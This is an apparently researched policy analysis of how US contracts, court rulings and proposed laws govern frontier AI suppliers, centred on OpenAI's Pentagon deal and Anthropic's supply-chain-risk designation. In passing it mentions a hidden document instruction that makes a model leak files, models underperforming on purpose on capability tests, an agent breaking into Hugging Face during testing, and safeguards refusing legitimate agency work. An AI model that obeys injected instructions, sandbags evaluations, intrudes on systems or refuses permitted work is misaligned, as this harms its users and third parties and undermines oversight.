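A ban on unapproved changes protects troops from a supplier that switches off a system during a dispute, but it could also delay a repair. Suppose a supplier discovers that a hidden instruction in a document can make its military model leak files. The fix would modify the system and might make it refuse some legitimate requests. GSA's clause lets the contractor make an urgent change under separate emergency rules, but NSPM-11 would require the military supplier to get approval first. The department could avoid this delay by approving certain kinds of security fix in advance and testing them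 afterwards.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of Defense on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point. Its disclosed terms address the same two subjects by citing existing law and department policy on surveillance, intelligence oversight and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, but it has not published the full text or specified the type of agreement.

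After criticism from users and from employees at OpenAI and Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit on access is easier to check than a limit on purpose, because a supplier can see which offices have accounts.

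The surveillance term restricts the department less than it appears to. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign smuggling network and the answer includes detailed profiles of Americans, the department could say it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or requiring a special procedure whenever they appear. The reference to applicable laws probably also leaves the department to interpret what the term forbids.

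OpenAI relies more on what it calls its safety stack. It runs the models only in the cloud, where it controls access and monitoring, and doesn't give the department copies to run on its own. OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work, and the company can run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. Unlike a claim for breach of contract, a classifier can stop a request before the harm occurs, but only if it can recognise the use as forbidden. A request to summarise 10,000 messages, for example, may not show where the messages came from or what officials will do with the summary.

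Nobody outside the agreement knows what happens if a classifier blocks a request that the department considers lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would want the block removed. The rule in NSPM-11 might also apply to classifier updates, because they arguably modify a system that the military depends on. If OpenAI needs approval for each update, its main safeguard depends on the customer that the safeguard is supposed to restrain. Altman told employees that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions", and he hoped that the government would put up with the safety stack because the models were good. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

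### Whom the terms protect

A government's interests as a buyer sometimes match the public's. For example, a tax agency and taxpayers both want the agency's model to keep tax records private. But a contract term that protects an agency can leave people outside it unprotected, or even put them in more danger.

| Term | Mainly protects | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership and deletion | The government | Protects people whose records it holds |
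| Export of data and the costs of leaving | The government | Little direct effect |
| Limits on foreign control | The government | Little effect on models the public can download |
| Automated assessments | The government | Could reveal wider dangers if officials share the results |
| Seven-day notice of weaker safeguards | The government | Could warn others, if officials pass it on |
| Summaries of a model's steps | The government and people its decisions affect | Helps with appeals if people can see the record |
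| OpenAI's surveillance limits | The public | Depends on the government's interpretation and OpenAI's filters |
| "Any lawful use" | The government | Removes a check on uses that are lawful but harmful |
| NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes | The government | Could also prevent a supplier from stopping an abuse |

The government could easily share what it learns through a contract. A contracting officer who learns that a model's safeguards have weakened could tell CAISI, which could check whether customers outside government face the same problem. If GSA found that a model gave dangerous help with cyberattacks, it could suspend its own use of the model, but hospitals and criminals would still have the same access unless the supplier or another authority acted.

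### Contracts and public law

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as surveillance and lethal force. A contract binds only those who sign it, and officials can negotiate it in private and change it without a vote. If the military monitored an American in breach of its agreement with OpenAI, that person would generally have no right to enforce the agreement, though constitutional and statutory protections would still apply. OpenAI could object, but the surveillance would be over before anyone resolved the dispute.

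Termination doesn't solve this, since it ends every use of the model, good or bad, and comes after the harm. It may also be impossible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its powers to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. She also points out that the administration is cutting back the standard procurement rules, which leaves more to each deal.

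The case for using contracts anyway is that they work quickly and need no new law. GSA went from its first draft to a usable clause in less than seven months, while Congress passed no law on frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contracts as a way for a government that can't build frontier models to gain leverage over the firms that do. The government can offer suppliers money and help with security, and it can threaten to end their contracts.

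An agency can clearly set terms for what it buys, but its legal authority to make rules for the whole government is less certain than supporters suggest. Palantir argued in its comments that GSA had no such independent authority. Speed is also not always an advantage. GSA's quickest draft was its worst, and most of the improvements came after companies, lawyers and civil liberties groups had seen the text. That process gave the GSA clause some of the public scrutiny that Tillipman finds missing from the military agreements, though GSA can still withdraw the clause without asking Congress.

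Contracts can sensibly set rules for government data, product changes and which agency staff may use a model's most dangerous abilities. They are poorly suited to deciding whether a government may monitor its own citizens with AI, because the government writes the terms and is the party that most needs limits. They can restrict what a company sells to other customers only if the government makes those restrictions a condition of buying from the company, and a supplier with no federal contracts could easily avoid that rule.

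## What happens when a supplier refuses a use the government wants?

The Department of Defense needed a supplier's agreement to get "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both. A court in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The second ruling lets the government exclude a supplier because of limits the supplier has openly built into its model.

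### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added the agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains much of the public evidence about what went wrong.

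Anthropic already gave the military looser terms than the public. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

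Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mostly practical reasons for the limits. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also called the limits essential to its founding purpose, so a more reliable model might not have ended the dispute.

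Two incidents made the department more suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's reliability. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

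### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too risky to use and too important to do without.

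Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to their military work.

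Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter that day.

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers military purchasing, and on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

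On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts, although other agencies could use its products. According to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June.

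### Does an open limit count as manipulation?

The two statutes look alike, but a few words made the difference:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
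| Products covered | National security systems | Certain information technology products |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. The department had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It also admitted procedural errors and had no record of which less drastic measures it had considered. Lin also found that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to impose his wider boycott.

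In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, says they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it manipulates Claude's design to deny some of its functions, even if it does so openly. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered its motive irrelevant. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they did not dispute Lin's conclusion under the other statute.

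Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, partly on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. For example, most people would not expect a sign banning "cars, lorries and other vehicles" to cover a pram. By the same logic, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Henderson also concluded from the law's history that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department disliked would count as a risk.

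Henderson's interpretation seems better, though the wording leaves room for Katsas's. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, so it presumably wanted the newer law to cover more people, which gives Katsas some support. But "any person" could add criminals and dishonest employees to foreign enemies without covering a supplier that openly limits its product. On Katsas's reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" also add very little, because almost any saboteur manipulates a product.

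### Was the designation retaliation?

The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin found that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The usage limits had been in place for two years before any official called them a supply chain risk, which happened only after the argument became public.

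The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. According to National Law Review, the majority noted that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of advocacy about AI safety. In the majority's view, the department acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term.

That refusal explains why the Department of Defense would want to stop using Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop as well, or why a military contractor should be unable to buy Claude for its civilian customers. Those measures look much more like punishment. Lin struck down Hegseth's boycott and, as MeriTalk reported, also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

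The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from defence work, which the department might well have ordered even if Amodei had said nothing publicly. But Lin also found the equally narrow section 3252 designation retaliatory, so the two courts did reach different conclusions about the same officials' motives.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation took effect. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough for Anthropic to respond afterwards because the matter was urgent. A war with Iran had begun within days of the break. Lin saw no urgency, and the department had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

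### The military's case

Suppose an officer is using a model to sort drone footage for signs of an ambush, and the model refuses because the task resembles a forbidden use. There may be no time to call the supplier or switch to another model, and soldiers could die even if the supplier's policy was sensible. A clear contract only partly helps, because someone still has to decide whether it allows a particular operation. After the Anthropic executive's question about the January operation, officials could reasonably wonder whether the company would challenge future operations too.

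Examining a model is not enough to fully predict what it will do. A supplier might train new refusals into the next version without realising that they would affect a military task. Voters can't hold a company's chief executive responsible for a war as they can elected officials. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

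Ending Anthropic's contract would not by itself have removed Claude from the military's systems, because contractors had built it into their own products. Hegseth decided to remove it entirely, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every system separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

### The supplier's case

Anthropic stated its limits in its usage policy, and its military customers had agreed to them. This differs from sabotage, in which someone hides a fault so that the buyer will rely on a product that doesn't work. A buyer who knows what a product won't do can plan for that or buy something else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch to another supplier.

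Suppliers also know things about their models that buyers don't. If a developer has seen its model make serious mistakes when it acts alone, it would be irresponsible to let someone connect that model to a weapon without a human check. It is in the public interest that at least some suppliers can refuse such uses without the government turning their other customers against them. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns after the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation did much damage, because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. But the valuation might have risen further without the designation.

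If the department was worried about Claude inside contractors' products, it could have written a contract term to keep Claude out of critical systems. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that jumping to a "never-before-used blacklisting authority" was "fundamental overreach", Courthouse News reported. A contract term would have protected the military with less damage to Anthropic's reputation, although the D.C. Circuit thought any exclusion on the same security grounds would be just as stigmatising.

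### What Anthropic could actually control

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence in the California case, it could not do so once Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, was running on the department's systems. It also could not see what people asked the model. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

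The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Each update is a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Those tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, as could tests of any other supplier's model.

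The D.C. Circuit also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. The main one discussed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model with its usual safeguards. Anthropic worked with its partners to adjust the service. The incident shows that a public model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it's weak evidence that the military's version would fail in combat.

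On this evidence, the department had good reason to look for another supplier, but much less reason to treat Anthropic as a threat to national security. The department's own behaviour supports this conclusion. The NSA, which is part of the department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the designation was in force.

### Does the ruling reach every safeguard?

The majority's definition of manipulation could cover almost any safeguard, but a safeguard that fits the definition is not automatically enough for an exclusion. An agency head also has to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The majority wrote that the department feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". In practice, the power is therefore most likely to affect limits that a customer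 disputes:

| Example | Does it fit the majority's definition? | Is exclusion likely? |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses to design a nerve agent | Yes | No, unless an agency claims a lawful need |
| A biology filter blocks a public health agency | Yes | No, if the supplier offers a suitable version |
| A supplier's filter blocks a military request | Yes | Yes, if the department considers the request lawful and necessary |
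| A contract forbids a use, but the model would allow it | Only if the supplier might build the limit in later | Yes, as happened to Anthropic |
| A cloud host threatens to cut off a customer for not paying | Probably | Only if an agency sees a serious security risk |

National Law Review also raises concerns about suppliers that can cut off a service for non-payment or send software updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company could be next if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. A logistics company seems less likely to be next, because section 4713 covers information technology products.

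The necessity requirement is a real limit, but the customer decides what is necessary. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the department on national security and didn't require it to show that Anthropic's limits were unreasonable. At the May hearing, Katsas also asked about Anthropic's restrictions on election denial and misinformation, so his concerns evidently went beyond weapons and surveillance. A supplier could therefore build a sensible safeguard, disclose it to customers and still face exclusion if an agency later wanted the safeguard removed.

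### When safeguards count against a supplier

A regulator wants an AI supplier to be able to refuse requests, update filters and close accounts, but a military customer may see these controls as a way for the supplier to interrupt an operation. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, better controls for public release can therefore give the government more grounds to exclude the supplier.

OpenAI's agreement with the department shows how much a supplier's treatment depends on its relationship with the department. OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using its models, so it has more direct control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But OpenAI accepted the department's "any lawful use" terms, and the department did not designate it a supply chain risk. If the main concern had been a supplier's technical power to interfere, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried officials more than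 Anthropic's.

The department and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits on Claude's use. Capability evaluations didn't decide the dispute, and the department had no test showing that Claude had become more dangerous or less reliable in the weeks before the break. When the government imposed export controls in June, it had the opposite worry, that the safeguards on Anthropic's public model were too weak.

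A separate military version with fewer refusals, such as Claude Gov, reduces this conflict. But the supplier and the department still have to agree on what that version is for, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether anyone should use AI for mass surveillance.

Contracts could at least make a disagreement over permitted uses less dangerous. A supplier could list the tasks its military model will refuse, let the department test each new version before switching to it, and promise to continue service for several months if either side ends the contract. Officials could then negotiate over the disclosed restrictions or find another supplier, and treat any hidden restriction as a security threat.

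### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

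Appeals courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing by the full court, but the request in Anthropic's case has a better chance than most because one of the three judges dissented and the California court reached a different result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

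Until a court or the department changes the designation, defence contractors have to treat the ban as active. It applies to them through contract clauses, contract changes and instructions from the department. They should find out where they use Claude, including in other companies' products, report it where their contracts require this, and remove it from work for the department when told to. In its March instructions, the department allowed 180 days for removal.

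The ban doesn't cover everything a contractor does, so a company could still use Claude on work for a hospital while keeping it out of a missile project. Shared systems are harder cases, such as payroll or personnel software that also serves staff on military contracts. The standard clause bans use "as part of the performance of the contract", but it's unclear whether that includes indirect support. Some contractors may remove Claude everywhere to be safe. Those that keep it should be careful if the department or a larger contractor asks them to certify that they don't use it, because a broadly worded certificate could cover more than the ban requires.

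## What do existing and proposed laws require of suppliers?

Unlike a contract, a law can bind suppliers that don't want government business. Legislators in the European Union, several American states and Congress have written or proposed such laws for frontier models. These can be compared by what triggers a duty, who tests the model, what the supplier must disclose, what the authority can forbid, and how the supplier can appeal.

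### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest rules in force. Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with less computation poses systemic risk, based on criteria that include test results, autonomy and reach. It presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

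Developers do most of the testing themselves. They must try to break their own safeguards, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice, under which they write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and usually bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in other ways.

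On the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have a right to be heard and can challenge decisions in the EU's courts.

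The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so these powers work best on hosted models, which a developer can still withdraw.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

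No California official tests the models or can block a release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the supplier defends itself in an ordinary court case. A supplier could therefore release a model that its own tests found dangerous, if its framework allowed this and it reported the results truthfully.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary for developers and their business partners.

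Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tam reports that the bill adds a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks. These frameworks let outsiders compare a company's promises with its behaviour. But the state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, the death, injury or damage has to come from a single incident, and the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. If a model helped criminals carry out 2,000 ransomware attacks that each cost $1 million, the total damage would be $2 billion, but none of the attacks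 would count as a catastrophe.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that has gone through the most public revision in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft of a broader Great American AI Act. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

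| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; quarterly reports on risks from internal use |
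| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation |

The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could easily pass. The verification organisation must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer hires this organisation, which creates a temptation to please the client, but the Commerce Department licenses it and can revoke the licence if models the organisation has verified turn out to be unsafe.

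The tiers have a gap because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, even if it used the model intensively inside the company. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is odd because the same section requires them to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, which let developers reach a given capability with less computation.

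The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of marginal risk, because it excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers on the grounds that a rival's model gives them too, so a series of small increases in risk is less likely to go unnoticed. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill doesn't address harm from the government's own lawful use of AI.

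The strongest power is the emergency order. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

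If this bill had been law in June 2026, the Secretary could still have acted against Fable 5 within hours, but Anthropic would have known what the government was worried about and what the company had to fix. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protection may be weaker than it looks, because officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as foreign access.

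The July version can be compared with the laws already described:

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compute, or designation for ability or reach | Compute, then revenue | Compute, then revenue | Compute, then revenue and spending |
| Who tests | Developer; Commission can test too | Developer | Developer | Developer; outside organisation assesses the largest |
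| Disclosure | Mostly to the AI Office | Framework and release reports to the public; incidents to the state | Similar, with faster incident reports | Similar, plus redacted audits |
| What officials can forbid | Further supply of a model | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Development, release or use, temporarily |
| Appeal | EU courts | Defence in court | Defence in court | Hearing, then federal court |

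The most controversial section would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The trade group CCIA argues for a single national rulebook, and its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it took so much power from the states.

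On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive. Obernolte hasn't formally backed the new version.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Two newer proposals would give the government more control. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Senators had already proposed a similar bar on release in September 2025, with the Department of Energy in charge of testing (*Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, Nextgov, 2025).

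Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Evaluators based at the company could examine a model much more closely than testers who have a week and an API. They might also come to share the company's outlook, so the agency should rotate them. Staffing is a larger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep pace with releases. It also argues that government testing could be faster and more independent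 than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. That supports SAFE's approach over MONITOR's, but only if Congress gives CAISI a much larger budget.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computation would be much easier to enforce than limits on capability growth. Enforcing a capability limit would require a reliable measure of growth, and the best models have repeatedly become too capable for existing tests to measure. A developer would also have a reason to let its model underperform on the tests.

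The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's network during a routine task, its developer would have to pay for the damage. This would give developers a reason to be careful even where nobody knows how to write a precise safety standard. Developers wouldn't be liable under this rule if a criminal deliberately used a model to break in, and victims of any attack may struggle to show which model caused it.

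The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process without describing the procedure. It calls the Secretary's emergency power "targeted" and says it is for serious and immediate dangers. That power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. FRONTIER's July text is not much faster. If officials took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verification organisation the day they finished, the largest developers would still have another year to hire one.

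Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control the House, which will probably help the stricter proposals there.

### Models, uses or companies?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that AI laws should target companies rather than individual models. They would regulate the few firms that spend very large sums on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. They consider thresholds based on a model's training computation brittle, because developers increasingly improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. Spending is harder to disguise, and a spending threshold exempts small firms.

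The best argument for regulating the whole company is that some dangers arise before a model is released. A thief can steal a developer's model weights, or the developer can lose control of a model that only its own staff use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that included an unreleased model. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which a rule for the whole company would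 have covered.

Company rules with a spending threshold don't cover a small firm that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because it spends far too little. European law probably wouldn't cover it either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

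Representative Pramila Jayapal has taken the company approach furthest. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), her framework would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. A charter could set conditions for how a company governs itself, but officials would learn little from it about a model trained in the charter's sixth year. Jayapal would require separate federal approval for high-risk systems. Having Congress vote on individual companies would also invite favouritism.

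The case for regulating how AI is used is that the same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another. A rule for hiring software can require an appeal for rejected applicants, no matter who built the model. Such rules work for employers and hospitals, which generally obey the law, but a ban on using AI for ransomware adds almost nothing to the existing ban on ransomware.

Regulating models fits the danger of misuse best, because ability depends on the particular model and access depends on how its developer releases it. A rule could require stricter safeguards when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities and the developer wants to offer it to people it hasn't vetted. Computation is a poor substitute for such tests, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, but they object to that measure, not to focusing on models. Capability tests are now good enough to serve as part of the basis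 for such a rule, at least for cyberattacks.

Rules that apply to a whole company are still the better choice for security, internal use and incident reporting, because these don't depend on any single release. A sensible law would use company size to decide which suppliers to monitor continuously, and a model's capabilities and access controls to decide what to require for each release. It would also have to let officials test downloadable models from small firms below the spending threshold.

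### What US officials can do under existing law

In the United States, an agency can require a licence only if Congress has given it the power. The president can't grant that power by order, as the Supreme Court made clear in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court also required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, which would very likely include requiring approval of every frontier model. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency.

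Existing statutes give officials a collection of partial powers:

| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Licences for exports of controlled technology | Needs an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking foreign transactions in a declared emergency | Needs a foreign interest; exempts informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first and collecting information from industry | Built to secure supply, not to stop a release |
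| Federal Trade Commission Act | Action against unfair or deceptive practices | Comes mostly after the fact |
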